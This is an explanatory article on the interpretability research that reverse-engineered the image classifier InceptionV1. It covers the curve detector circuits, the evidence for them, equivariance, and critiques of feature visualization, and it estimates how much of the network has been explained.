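# The InceptionV1 circuits project and the lag between a model's release and its understanding

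## InceptionV1 and the project to reverse-engineer it

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers at Google and two American universities published it in September 2014 under the name GoogLeNet, and both names are still used. Anyone with a copy could inspect every number inside it, yet the first detailed accounts of how those numbers turn pixels into a recognized curve or a dog's head appeared only around 2020 and 2021. A small team at OpenAI wrote most of these accounts, which cover part of the network. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, still called the way its later layers divide up their work "an enigma". This history might mean that our understanding of language models, the far larger networks that write text, will also trail their release by many years and never become complete.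 It might instead mean only that few people tried to understand InceptionV1.

### A layer in miniature

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that most of its layers apply the same small calculation at every position of the image. Take a grey-scale image in which each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a neuron with nine weights in a 3×3 square, every row of which reads −1, 0, +1. To get the neuron's response at one position, multiply each of the nine pixels there by the weight in the same place and add up the products. Some patches and their sums:

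- right column white, the rest black: 3
- white all over: 0
- left column white, the rest black: −3

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces any negative sum with zero, so the neuron outputs 3, 0 and 0. The neuron responds to a vertical edge with the bright side on the right.

Sliding the same nine weights across the image produces a grid of responses, one per position. The researchers who studied InceptionV1 count the whole grid as one neuron because a single set of weights produces it. Engineers more often call it a channel.

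Now add another neuron with the signs reversed, which responds to edges with the bright side on the left. A neuron in the next layer that gives each of the two a weight of +1 will output 3 for either kind of edge and 0 for a blank patch. It detects vertical edges and ignores which side is bright. InceptionV1 has neurons in its second layer that work in roughly this way, with more inputs and messier weights. The general rule for a neuron's response at position p is

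response(p) = max(0, b + Σ w(i, d) × a(i, p + d))

where i runs over the neurons of the previous layer, d runs over the places in the small square, a(i, p + d) is the response of neuron i at the corresponding position, and b is a constant. Nobody chooses the weights w by hand. Training sets them, through a very long series of small automatic adjustments that reduce the network's errors on labelled photographs.

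### The network

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, for the 2014 ImageNet image-recognition challenge and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). Contestants had about 1.2 million training photographs, each with one correct label out of 1,000. The organizers ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. GoogLeNet won with 6.67%. The runner-up had 7.32%, and the winner two years earlier had 16.4% without outside data.

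Szegedy and colleagues reached the 6.67% error by averaging the answers of seven networks, each run on 144 crops of every photograph. A single network with a single crop had an error of 10.07%. The later project set out to explain a single network.

That network is 22 layers deep counting only layers with parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts), or 27 counting the pooling layers too, which summarize neighbouring positions by their largest or average value. The layer-by-layer figures in the paper add up to about 6.8 million parameters. Szegedy and colleagues say the network has a twelfth as many parameters as the 2012 winner.

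InceptionV1 begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine "Inception modules" and a layer that produces scores for the 1,000 categories. Each module splits into four branches and joins their results at its end. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) defines a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to what the parallel sequences compute. One branch uses 1×1 weights, which only mix neurons at the same position. Another uses 3×3 weights, a third uses 5×5 weights, and the fourth applies pooling and then 1×1 weights.

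A 1×1 bottleneck layer before each 3×3 and 5×5 layer reduces the number of input channels. In the module that the project calls mixed3b, the 5×5 branch reduces 256 input channels to 32 and then produces 96. This takes about 85,000 weights, whereas a direct 5×5 layer from 256 channels to 96 would take about 614,000. The bottleneck also makes the weights harder to interpret, because its neurons tend to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The researchers usually worked around this by multiplying the two sets of weights together and interpreting the product, which ignores the ReLU between the layers.

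Szegedy and colleagues designed InceptionV1 mainly for computational efficiency. They aimed for about 1.5 billion multiply-and-add operations per image so that the network would be practical to use, and their stated goals did not include making it understandable to humans. They also admitted that they could not tell whether the theory behind the design was responsible for the result. So even the people who knew the architecture best had no explanation of what the trained weights did, although they could describe the network's layout and report its score.

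Distill, the online machine-learning journal that published the later project, puts the number of neurons in InceptionV1 at around 10,000. The outputs of the convolutional layers and modules in the 2014 paper total only about 5,800. Adding the bottlenecks, and two side classifiers that the designers used in training and then discarded, brings the total to about 9,600, which is probably how the larger figure arose. Any quoted share of "all neurons" therefore depends on which total is used.

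### Features, circuits and feature visualization

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares understanding a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions. Compiling translates code that programmers can read into instructions that a computer can run but people struggle to follow. Researchers had often visualized the weights of a first layer, because these connect directly to red, green and blue pixel values and can be displayed as small images. Deeper weights connect neurons to other neurons, so a weight of 0.4 between two of them can't be interpreted until somebody knows what both respond to. Voss and her colleagues knew of nobody who had mapped weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms before the circuits project.

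In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, an early talk on the project, Olah described two difficult steps, first understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights between them.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a *feature* as a function that assigns one number to an input image or patch. They were interested in features that track a property a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Inside the network, a feature corresponds to a *direction*, a weighted combination of neurons in one layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron, and the team mostly worked with those.

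A *circuit* is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The miniature example above has three features and two weights. One real circuit ends in a car detector in the layer mixed4c, roughly the middle of the network. This neuron takes input from window and wheel detectors in the layer before. The weights between any two neurons in a convolutional network form a small grid, with one number per relative position. Positive weights excite the later neuron and negative weights inhibit it. The car detector's grids have higher weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so someone who knows what the inputs are can read a crude description of a car off the weights.

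A *feature visualization* is the main tool for finding out which inputs a neuron responds to. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, describe it as a synthetic image that drives one chosen neuron as strongly as possible. An optimizer starts from random noise and repeatedly alters the pixels to raise the neuron's response. The changes remain in the final image because they raised the response, so the image shows a cause of it. A photograph that activates the neuron doesn't by itself show which feature caused the response. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to clocks may be responding to their round edges.

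However, the picture shows only what a neuron responds to most strongly, and the neuron could respond weakly to something quite different. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) raised this concern about their own method in *Curve Detectors* and addressed it by also sampling photographs across the whole range of responses. In diagrams, the team used the pictures much as a programmer uses variable names, since a picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than "4b:409".

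### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* opened the project's published work with three claims, which its authors labelled speculative:

1. Features are the basic unit of neural networks, they correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these rigorously too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. Olah and colleagues called this universality.

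Olah and colleagues took the form of their claims from Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists kept two of them, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong statement was worth making even at the risk of being wrong, and they meant their claims partly as advice about how to study networks.

The claim about features was the contested one at the time. Many papers had reported neurons that seemed to respond to faces, wheels or sentiment. Sceptics answered that image classifiers rely mostly on texture or on patterns people cannot see, and that researchers had misread the neurons. A neuron that detects dog fur, for instance, will look like a dog detector on almost any set of photographs. *Zoom In* relies heavily on the team's experience in its reply. After thousands of hours studying individual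 neurons, they believed that the typical one is understandable. A sceptic cannot easily check such a report, and the team seems to have known this, because several of the later articles each examine a single family of neurons at length.

Olah and colleagues offered only anecdotal evidence for universality. They wrote that the research could continue if universality proved false, but researchers would then have to focus on a few especially important networks and hope that these stopped changing every year.

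### The team and the Circuits thread

The published articles date from 2020 and 2021, but the work behind them began earlier at another company, Google, where Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in 2017. Its appendix shows pictures for the neurons of all nine Inception modules. They found textures in the early modules, then parts of objects, then neurons specific to snake heads or turtle shells, and in the last module mostly "nonsensical collages". A 2018 follow-up, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined such pictures with other techniques, for example to show how a floppy-ear detector affects the label "Labrador retriever". Both papers are about what neurons respond to. Work on explaining neurons through their weights also began in 2018, when Olah built the first tools for it, according to the author notes in *Zoom In*.

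By 2020 the core of the group was OpenAI's Clarity team: Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. Shan Carter and Chelsea Voss co-authored several articles, and Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim contributed code. Anyone could join the discussion in an open channel on Distill's Slack, a chat service. In his talk, Olah counted more than 300 members, of whom about 20 were active and about ten were researchers with their own circuits projects. When Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) published *Curve Circuits*, the Slack had more than 600 people, most of whom were presumably there to read.

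Distill published the results as a "thread", a series of short articles with invited comments from outside experts. It asked readers to treat the contents as early-stage exploratory research, and it left the decision on new articles to the authors of previous ones, with an uninvolved editor to settle disagreements. That is a lighter filter than ordinary journal review. Gorton (2024) nonetheless describes the thread as the original project of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. Its nine articles are:

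1. *Zoom In*, 10 March 2020: the three claims, with examples.
2. An overview of early vision, April 2020: a sorting of all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families.
3. *Curve Detectors*, between April and December 2020: the behaviour of ten neurons in mixed3b that respond to curved edges.
4. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, 8 December 2020: rotated, rescaled, mirrored and recoloured copies of the same feature, with matching symmetries in their weights.
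5. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, 27 January 2021: fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other.
6. *Curve Circuits*, 30 January 2021: the algorithm behind the curve detectors, and a reconstruction of it with hand-set weights.
7. *Visualizing Weights*, 4 February 2021: methods for displaying and reading weights between hidden layers.
8. *Branch Specialization*, 5 April 2021: the tendency of related neurons to gather in the same branch.
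9. *Weight Banding*, April 2021: horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layer's weights in several common image classifiers, and their cause.

The newsletter Dynamically Typed covered the early-vision overview in April 2020 and *Weight Banding* a year later. On the thread's page, Distill promised further articles, but the list stayed at nine after the journal announced a break following five years of publishing.

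## How the curve detectors were explained

The team studied ten neurons in the layer mixed3b, called curve detectors, more closely than any other part of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved edges in one range of orientations, and Olah and colleagues put the radius of a typical curve at about 60 pixels. The curve detectors formed during training, which rewarded only correct labels.

Cammarata, Goh and their co-authors chose curves partly because they fall between edges, which nearly everyone accepted that neurons detect, and objects such as ears or cars, for which many doubted the reported detectors. A computer can also draw any number of curves with a known radius and angle, and the curve detectors' layer, mixed3b, is close enough to the pixels that a person can follow every connection back to the image. Few neurons in InceptionV1 have all these advantages, so the curve detectors show how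 well the project could explain a neuron under good conditions but are a poor guide to how well it explained the average one.

### Four claims and seven arguments

It is fairly easy to show that when one of these neurons responds strongly, there is a curve in the image. The team set out to defend four more contentious claims:

- *Causality:* the curve itself causes the response, and not something else that tends to accompany curves in photographs. The evidence comes from feature visualization and from attribution, a way of tracing a response back to its inputs.
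- *Generality:* the neurons respond to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. Computer-drawn curves are the main test.
- *Purity:* the neurons have no meaningful second function. The team relied here on hand-labelled photographs from the whole range of responses, on attribution, and on the weights.
- *Family:* the ten neurons together cover every orientation. Rotated photographs and drawn curves test this.

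Olah and colleagues sorted the evidence into seven arguments, and recommended the same seven for testing other features:

1. Feature visualization: images optimized to excite the neurons show curves.
2. Dataset examples: the ImageNet photographs that excite them most contain curves in the expected orientation.
3. Synthetic examples: the neurons respond to drawn curves near the expected orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
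4. Joint tuning: as a photograph rotates, one neuron gradually stops responding and its neighbour starts.
5. Feature implementation: the incoming weights form a readable algorithm for detecting curves.
6. Feature use: the later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. Handwritten circuits: a network whose weights a person has set, following the same plan, behaves much like the original.

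Neuroscientists had long studied living neurons with photographs, drawn stimuli and tuning tests. They could not use the last three arguments in the same way, because nobody can measure the strength of every connection in a brain.

### What makes 3b:379 respond

When the team optimized images to excite the curve neurons, they got curves every time. They also added a term that rewards variety among the images, which should bring out any unrelated stimulus that excites a neuron about equally well. They still got only curves, which rules out the usual kind of polysemantic neuron.

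The team turned to photographs to look for a weaker second function. Because some of the work was manual, they studied only one neuron, number 379 in mixed3b, or 3b:379. Its sum before the ReLU averages about −200, well below the zero it must exceed to produce any output. It exceeds zero, or fires, in about 11% of cases, and its responses become exponentially rarer as they get stronger.

The team then sampled photographs at random from each level of response. The strongest responses came from curves that resembled the neuron's feature visualization. Weak positive responses came from flawed curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly off the orientation that excites the neuron most. Photographs with responses near zero mostly had straight lines or no arcs. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation.

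Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so the team used attribution to check what in them caused the response. In the notation of the previous section, each input contributes

contribution(i, d) = w(i, d) × a(i, p + d)

to the neuron's sum, so the products state how much each neuron i at each place d pushed the response up or down. The team turned the whole set of products into a picture by optimizing an image to excite the contributing neurons in proportion. The pictures showed curves.

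Cammarata also labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves in an opposing orientation. His labels matched the neuron's strong responses well, but it also fired for many images he had labelled as containing no curve. When the team ran attribution on these images, they found subtle curves in many. Cammarata had found faint curves hard to judge because staring at hundreds of curves had given him afterimages, and the team concluded that in these cases the neuron detected curves better than he did.

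This may well be true, but it is the least convincing step in the study. A single author did the labelling, and the team excused many of the mismatches using a method that itself produces pictures of curves when curve-like inputs are active. A second person labelling the disputed photographs at high contrast would have been a better check.

3b:379 rarely responds strongly, so most of its firings are weak, and most of the images labelled as curves fall where it fires weakly or not at all. The team therefore weighted each response by its strength instead of publishing a precision-recall curve, the standard plot of the share of a detector's alarms that are right against the share of targets it finds. Suppose that in 100 positions a neuron outputs 10 nine times, 200 once, and otherwise 0. The strong response is a tenth of the firings but makes up 200 of the total output of 290, or 69%. Later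 layers receive the output, so weighting by strength is arguably the better measure of the neuron's effect on the network.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The other 45% came from images that a person did not label as curves in that neuron's orientation, which the team attributed to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. Still, the figures are much stronger evidence that the neuron mostly detects curves than that it detects only curves.

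### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Photographs come without labels for radius or angle, so the team drew their own curves and varied both systematically. These drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to ImageNet images. The responses don't follow a bell curve, so this is less improbable than it sounds, but it is still a very strong response to a plain arc. The neurons responded most strongly to the orientations and curvatures shown in their feature visualizations. Changing the colours or filling in the shapes made little difference.

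Each curve detector responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter, because an arc of fixed length turns through more angles as its radius shrinks. Eventually the arc closes into a circle, which contains every orientation. A straight edge is a curve of infinite radius, and the detectors respond to edges weakly and only within a narrow band of angles.

That last result suggested that the neurons might respond to any shape pointing the right way. To test this, the team drew angles with two straight arms. The neurons responded weakly when either arm was tangent to the preferred curve, and most strongly when both arms nearly were, which is where the angle looks most like the curve. When the team rounded off the corner in stages, the response grew stronger at each stage. So roundness itself matters, at least for shapes of this type.

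To test the claim that the neurons form a family, the team rotated photographs that excited one neuron and recorded the responses of all ten. Each neuron's response rose and fell smoothly around one orientation, and as it fell, the next neuron's response rose. The neurons' preferred orientations are not all 36 degrees apart, as they would be if evenly spaced. Neurons with two preferred orientations partly fill the gaps, and Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports additional curve features there.

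Researchers have since reused the test on newer architectures. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes images in which every patch holds a curve of a given angle and curvature, and plots each candidate feature's strongest response at each angle. The paper studies vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and are built quite differently from InceptionV1, so the method at least doesn't depend on convolution.

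### From early curves to later curves

The project described what the neurons respond to and made the more unusual claim that people can read from the weights how those responses come about.

The computation begins with Gabor filters, neurons that respond to a short edge or stripe at one angle. The network combines these into rough line detectors, then into better line detectors and small early curve detectors, and then into the curve detectors of mixed3b. At each stage, a neuron gets positive weights from neurons that detect simpler shapes along the tangent of its own shape. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters, which is the size of the curve circuit.

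The final step, from layer mixed3a to mixed3b, removes a defect in the curve detectors. The early detectors in mixed3a resemble the later ones, but each also responds weakly to the opposite curve, turned by 180 degrees. The team called these extra responses echoes.

A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early detector to each later one. Olah and colleagues found the following pattern in the grids:

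- If the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights trace the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. An early detector therefore excites the later one when it finds a small piece of curve at any point where the large curve should pass.
- If the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative.
- If the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two agree better.
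- For a later detector with a different orientation, the same grids appear again, rotated.

Here is a much smaller version. Take a later detector for an arch, a curve that bulges upward, and consider only three places on it: the left end, the top and the right end. At each place there are four early detectors, for small curves that bulge up, left, right and down. The invented weights are:

| Early detector for a curve that bulges | Left end | Top | Right end |
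|---|---|---|---|
| up | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| left | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| down | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The constant b is −2, and early detectors output numbers from 0 to 4. Now show the network three images.

For an arch, the "up" detectors output 4 at all three places, which adds 4 + 8 + 4 = 16. The arch's left end also leans left and its right end leans right, so the "left" and "right" detectors output 2 there and add 2 each. The sum is 20, and subtracting 2 gives an output of 18.

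A small downward curve at each of the three places makes the "down" detectors output 4, which adds −16 in total. The "up" detectors respond weakly to these opposite curves, an effect called an echo, and output 1 at each place, which adds 4 in total. Including the constant brings the sum to −14, which the ReLU turns into 0.

A straight edge through the top looks half like each kind of curve, so "up" and "down" both output 2 there. Their contributions, +4 and −4, cancel, leaving only the constant, and the output is again 0.

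Without the bottom row of the table, both wrong images would give an output of 4 − 2 = 2. The negative weights remove the echoes in this example and probably in the real network too. The real detectors still respond somewhat to edges, though.

Turning everything a quarter turn clockwise gives the detector for a curve that bulges right. The three places become the top end, the rightmost point and the bottom end, and the row for "up" becomes the row for "right". Four such detectors have 48 weights in total, but a person who understands the 12 weights of the first detector understands the rest.

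### Rotated copies

Mathematicians call a function f equivariant if transforming its input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output: f(g·x) = g·f(x). Here x is an image, g a rotation and f(x) the list of responses of the ten curve detectors. If a curve produces the responses

(0, 0, 3, 7, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

and the detectors are exactly 36 degrees apart, then the same curve rotated by 36 degrees produces

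(0, 0, 0, 3, 7, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Rotating the image has the same effect as shifting the list by one place. Nobody built this property into InceptionV1, but convolution provides the corresponding property for position, so the team didn't have to study thousands of copies of each neuron.

Equivariance greatly reduces the work of reading weights. If ten early detectors connect to ten later ones, there are 100 grids of weights. But if only the angle between the two detectors matters, there are ten different grids, each in ten rotated versions. The grid for a difference of 36 degrees clockwise is also the mirror image of the grid for 36 degrees anticlockwise, and matching mirror images in this way leaves six. The reduction is greater for larger families. Olah told 80,000 Hours that it was about 50-fold for the curve circuit as a whole. On that estimate, understanding the circuit's 50,000 parameters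 is equivalent to understanding about 1,000.

Olah and colleagues found this kind of repetition in many other places. Rotated copies are common in the early layers. Colour detectors come in versions for different hues up to the seventh or eighth layer. Circle detectors come in different sizes, usually in different layers, because the same pattern of weights combines small curves into small circles and large curves into large ones. In the middle layers, mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more prominent than rotated copies.

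They also used equivariance to predict which features a new network would form. They trained a network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. Its test accuracy was very poor because they had made no effort to tune it. But as they had predicted, it developed curve detectors, as well as counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for object boundaries, parted fur and small, sharply curved bulges. Only the kinds of features that formed tested the prediction, because the design guaranteed rotated copies of whatever formed.

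Researchers can rely on the symmetry only to a point. The team first had to find the families by going through neurons one by one. A neuron may also have a connection that the rest of its family lacks, and anyone who studies only the shared template will miss it. Olah and colleagues said they chose the four curve detectors that illustrate the pattern for their clean weights and even spacing, so the other six are presumably messier.

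### Rewriting the circuit by hand

People can find a story in almost any set of numbers if they look long enough, so the team tested their explanation by trying to build curve detectors from it. This is similar to clean-room reimplementation in software engineering, where a programmer writes a new version of a program from a description of what it does, without copying the code.

In his talk on the project, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network, with hundreds of neurons across five layers leading up to curve detectors. The program followed the plan described above and took no weights from InceptionV1 or from training. The team then showed the same drawn curves to this network and to InceptionV1. According to *Curve Circuits*, the handmade neurons approximate InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations.

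This is a strong test because a vague explanation cannot pass it. The statement that "the network combines lines into curves" does not specify how strong each weight should be, where it goes in the grid, or what suppresses the response to a straight line. If the team had overlooked something essential, their network would probably have failed to detect curves. Olah told 80,000 Hours that one can also splice handwritten weights back into a network in place of the part they imitate, and called this "a very high standard for understanding systems".

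The handmade curve detectors reproduce the geometry of InceptionV1's but leave out most of the rest, so they cope much less well with different colours and textures. This is a substantial omission, because that variation is much of what makes finding curves in photographs difficult. When Cammarata traced the connections for *Curve Circuits*, he found that InceptionV1's shape neurons take in more and more information about texture and colour from layer to layer.

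A working handmade copy also shows only that the team's algorithm can detect curves, not that InceptionV1 uses it. Two programs can sort a list in different ways and produce identical results, so comparing their outputs would not distinguish them. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the algorithm comes from its weights, which have the pattern the algorithm requires. The handmade copy is still needed to show that this pattern is enough to detect curves. A more demanding test would be to put the handmade detectors into InceptionV1 and measure how much accuracy it loses on photographs.

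The team applied a related test to another circuit. An explanation of a circuit should predict the effect of damaging it. Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify right-facing animals, as the explanation predicted.

### Gaps that the team admitted

Most of the early criticism of the curve work came from the researchers who did it. They found that tiny changes in the angle or curvature of a drawn curve, barely visible to a person, could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations. The same sensitivity appears as early as the second layer. This sensitivity weakens the argument from synthetic examples, and therefore the claim of generality, because a neuron that responds to one arc and much less to a nearly identical one is a rather unreliable curve detector. The broad pattern across thousands of drawings still holds,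 and so does the interpretation of the weights. But the explanation describes how the neurons behave on average, and nobody has used it to predict exactly where they fail.

The argument from implementation has a similar gap. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, and they left out the ReLU inside the bottleneck when they read the weights. They saw nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of firing. The handwritten version shows that a curve detector can work without the small weights, but their effect on real photographs is unknown. They could contribute to the tolerance for colour and texture that the handwritten neurons lack, or to the 45% of output from images that Cammarata didn't label as curves.

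The team also clearly observed a behaviour that it could not explain. The curve detectors respond slightly more if short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The same "combing" occurs in curve detectors from several other networks. It might reflect the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, or help the network to detect fur. It might also be an accident of how the network is built. Edge detectors in the second layer receive negative weights from perpendicular lines in the first, so exciting a curve detector with perpendicular lines could be a simple way of suppressing something else. The team did not favour any of these explanations.

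Even with all seven arguments, Olah and colleagues claimed only that any second stimulus must be rare or weak. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it is a weaker claim than that the detectors respond only to curves.

The label "curve detector" becomes harder to apply one layer later. The neuron 4a:406 seems to detect upward-facing curves, but puzzlingly it also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so "tilted circle" describes it better. Anyone who had run only the drawn-curve test on 4a:406 would have misnamed it, and the team cited this case in conceding that naming a neuron is sometimes a matter of judgement. The case does little to weaken the argument from use, since a tilted rim is curved.

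### Falsifiability

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued more generally that the field relied too heavily on intuition, and that pictures and suggestive examples of what single neurons respond to had in some cases produced an illusion of progress. They wanted researchers to start from such intuitions and then state hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

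The complaint applies most strongly to feature visualization and dataset examples. A person sees a curve in a picture and writes "curve detector", and it's hard to say what picture would have changed their mind. The complaint applies much less to the drawn curves and the rotated photographs. If 3b:379 had been a clock detector, a bare arc should not have excited it so strongly, and if the ten neurons had been unrelated, their responses would not have passed from one to the next as a photograph turned. The 55% figure falls in between, because it's unclear what percentage would refute the claim that a neuron detects curves.

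Olah and colleagues had themselves argued a few months earlier that interpretability should adopt falsifiability as its standard. They thought small circuits were the best place to apply it, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They accepted that a claim about ten neurons reveals very little about the network as a whole. The two sides were closer on falsifiability than one would guess from the titles of their papers. The handwritten circuit is about as falsifiable as interpretability research had been up to then, but it covers only one small family of neurons. For most other neurons, the team offered the kind of evidence that Leavitt and Morcos distrusted.

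### How much feature visualization proves

Two later studies tested feature visualization directly. In one of them, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested whether it helped people predict what excites neurons in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a neuron and then picked which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. Guessing would give 50% correct answers. Participants scored 82% when the references were synthetic images made by feature visualization, and 92% when they were ordinary photographs that strongly excite the neuron.

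Feature visualizations are informative, but a handful of photographs is more informative and easier to produce. This result doesn't settle which of the two better distinguishes what activates a neuron from what merely correlates with its activation. For example, a participant who wrongly believed that neuron 3b:379 detects clocks would still do well on many pairs of photographs.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) challenged the causal argument in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built networks that behave normally on photographs but whose feature visualizations are arbitrary pictures unrelated to that behaviour. This works because the optimized images look so unlike photographs that a network can process the two by different routes. They also found that ordinary networks process feature visualizations quite differently from natural images. Finally, they proved that without further assumptions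 about a network, what maximizes a neuron's response reveals very little about how that neuron responds to other inputs.

This objection undermines feature visualization as an independent proof of causality. The optimized image does show a cause of the response, but that cause may operate only in similarly strange images. The objection also applies to the pictures the team used to display attribution, since they come from the same optimization. The products of weights and responses behind those pictures are unaffected, because they are ordinary arithmetic on real photographs.

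The synthetic examples and the rotation tests also remain valid evidence, because neither uses optimized images. The rotation tests used real photographs and led to the same conclusion as the synthetic examples, which addresses the possible objection that drawn arcs are also unlike photographs. The handwritten circuit doesn't depend on feature visualization either, because the team compared responses to drawn curves.

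Interpreting the weights is less simple, because the team mostly identified the neurons at both ends of a weight by their feature visualizations. If those were misleading, the team could have misread the algorithm too. Olah answered a version of this worry in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a few months before the study by Geirhos and his colleagues. He said that the pictures mainly serve as names for neurons and are not decisive evidence about them. To trust a neuron's name, one checks how earlier neurons produce that neuron, then checks those, and so on back to the pixels, whose meaning is certain. He added that this is a lot of work.

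The explanation of the curve detectors is well supported because the chain behind them has only five layers and the team traced it. The chain behind a dog-head detector in the middle of the network is far longer and passes through many polysemantic neurons. The studies by Borowski, Geirhos and their colleagues therefore barely weaken the account of the curve detectors, but they matter more for the neurons that the team named by looking at a picture and some photographs.

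### Later tests of the circuit

Other researchers have checked parts of the account. The argument from use assumes that later shape detectors are built from curves. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) tests this on a neuron called conv4:53, which responds to concentric circles. The researchers removed weights from the network while trying to preserve the neuron's response to quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and rotations. Responses to arcs at different rotations depended on distinct sets of weights, while responses to arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared weights, as one would expect if the neuron combines separate detectors for each orientation, each tolerant of size. The researchers also drew right-angled corners to match the arcs, since a corner touches the corresponding arc at its end points and might partly excite an arc detector.

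The most important revision came in June 2026, in *Structuring Sparsity* by Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata. They question whether the individual neuron is the right unit of analysis. They find that InceptionV1's curve detectors all read from one continuous "curve manifold", a smooth set of points in the layer's activity where nearby points represent similar curves.

A simplified picture shows how ten neurons can share one such object. Let θ be the orientation of a curve, and suppose the layer stores it as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, which together mark a point on a circle. A neuron with preferred orientation θᵢ can then compute

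max(0, cos θᵢ · cos θ + sin θᵢ · sin θ − c) = max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ) − c).

Like any other neuron, this one takes a weighted sum of its inputs, here two, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. With c = 0.8 it responds to curves within about 37 degrees of its preferred orientation, in a smooth bump like those in the rotation tests. Ten such neurons, each with its own θᵢ, give the whole family, but together they represent only one variable, the angle of the curve. The real manifold is more complicated. Fel and colleagues also report higher Fourier modes, which go through two or more cycles as the curve makes one full turn and allow narrower bumps.

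This is consistent with the experiments of 2020 and 2021. The neurons still respond to curves, and the weights still rotate. If the neurons are samples from a single continuous manifold, that also explains why the weights rotate so neatly. *Zoom In* had presented the ten neurons as clear examples of features that correspond to directions. If Fel and his colleagues are right, each neuron instead measures part of a larger feature that no single direction captures. It would also mean that researchers had described the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1 accurately for six years before anyone identified that larger feature.

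## How much of the network was explained

In a tutorial at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons (30%) "quite well". The curve circuit's 50,000 parameters, which he mentioned to 80,000 Hours a year later, make up only 0.7% of the network. The two figures are compatible because in the talk he counted neurons that somebody could describe, while in the interview he counted weights that somebody could explain to a much higher standard.

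Coverage is the share of a network that people have explained, so a coverage figure has to specify what it counts and how deep the explanation goes. These are the main figures for InceptionV1:

| What is counted | Depth of explanation | Division | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons understood "quite well" | Olah's judgement in mid-2020 | 3,000 ÷ 10,000 | 30% |
| Early-vision neurons | a place in a catalogue of families | 1,056 ÷ 10,000 | 11% |
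| Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors | at least one article about the family | 25 ÷ 10,000 | 0.25% |
| Curve detectors in mixed3b | seven lines of evidence, including a handmade copy | 10 ÷ 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Parameters of the largest circuit | "carefully understood" | 50,000 ÷ 6,800,000 | 0.7% |

All these shares are approximate. The count of 1,056 early-vision neurons (64 + 64 + 192 + 256 + 480) excludes the bottlenecks. If the network total excludes them too, the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published add up to only 5,808 neurons, and the catalogue covers 18% of the network.

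The 50,000 is a spoken estimate. Olah introduced it with "I guess probably" and didn't explain how he had counted. The method matters because the team usually read weights after multiplying each bottleneck into the layer behind it. In that form, a curve detector in mixed3b has 256 × 25 = 6,400 incoming weights. The network stores only 32 × 25 = 800 for it, plus a bottleneck that it shares with the 95 other neurons in its branch. If Olah was counting multiplied-out weights, the network's total should be counted the same way, which makes it about 25 million and the circuit 0.2% of the network.

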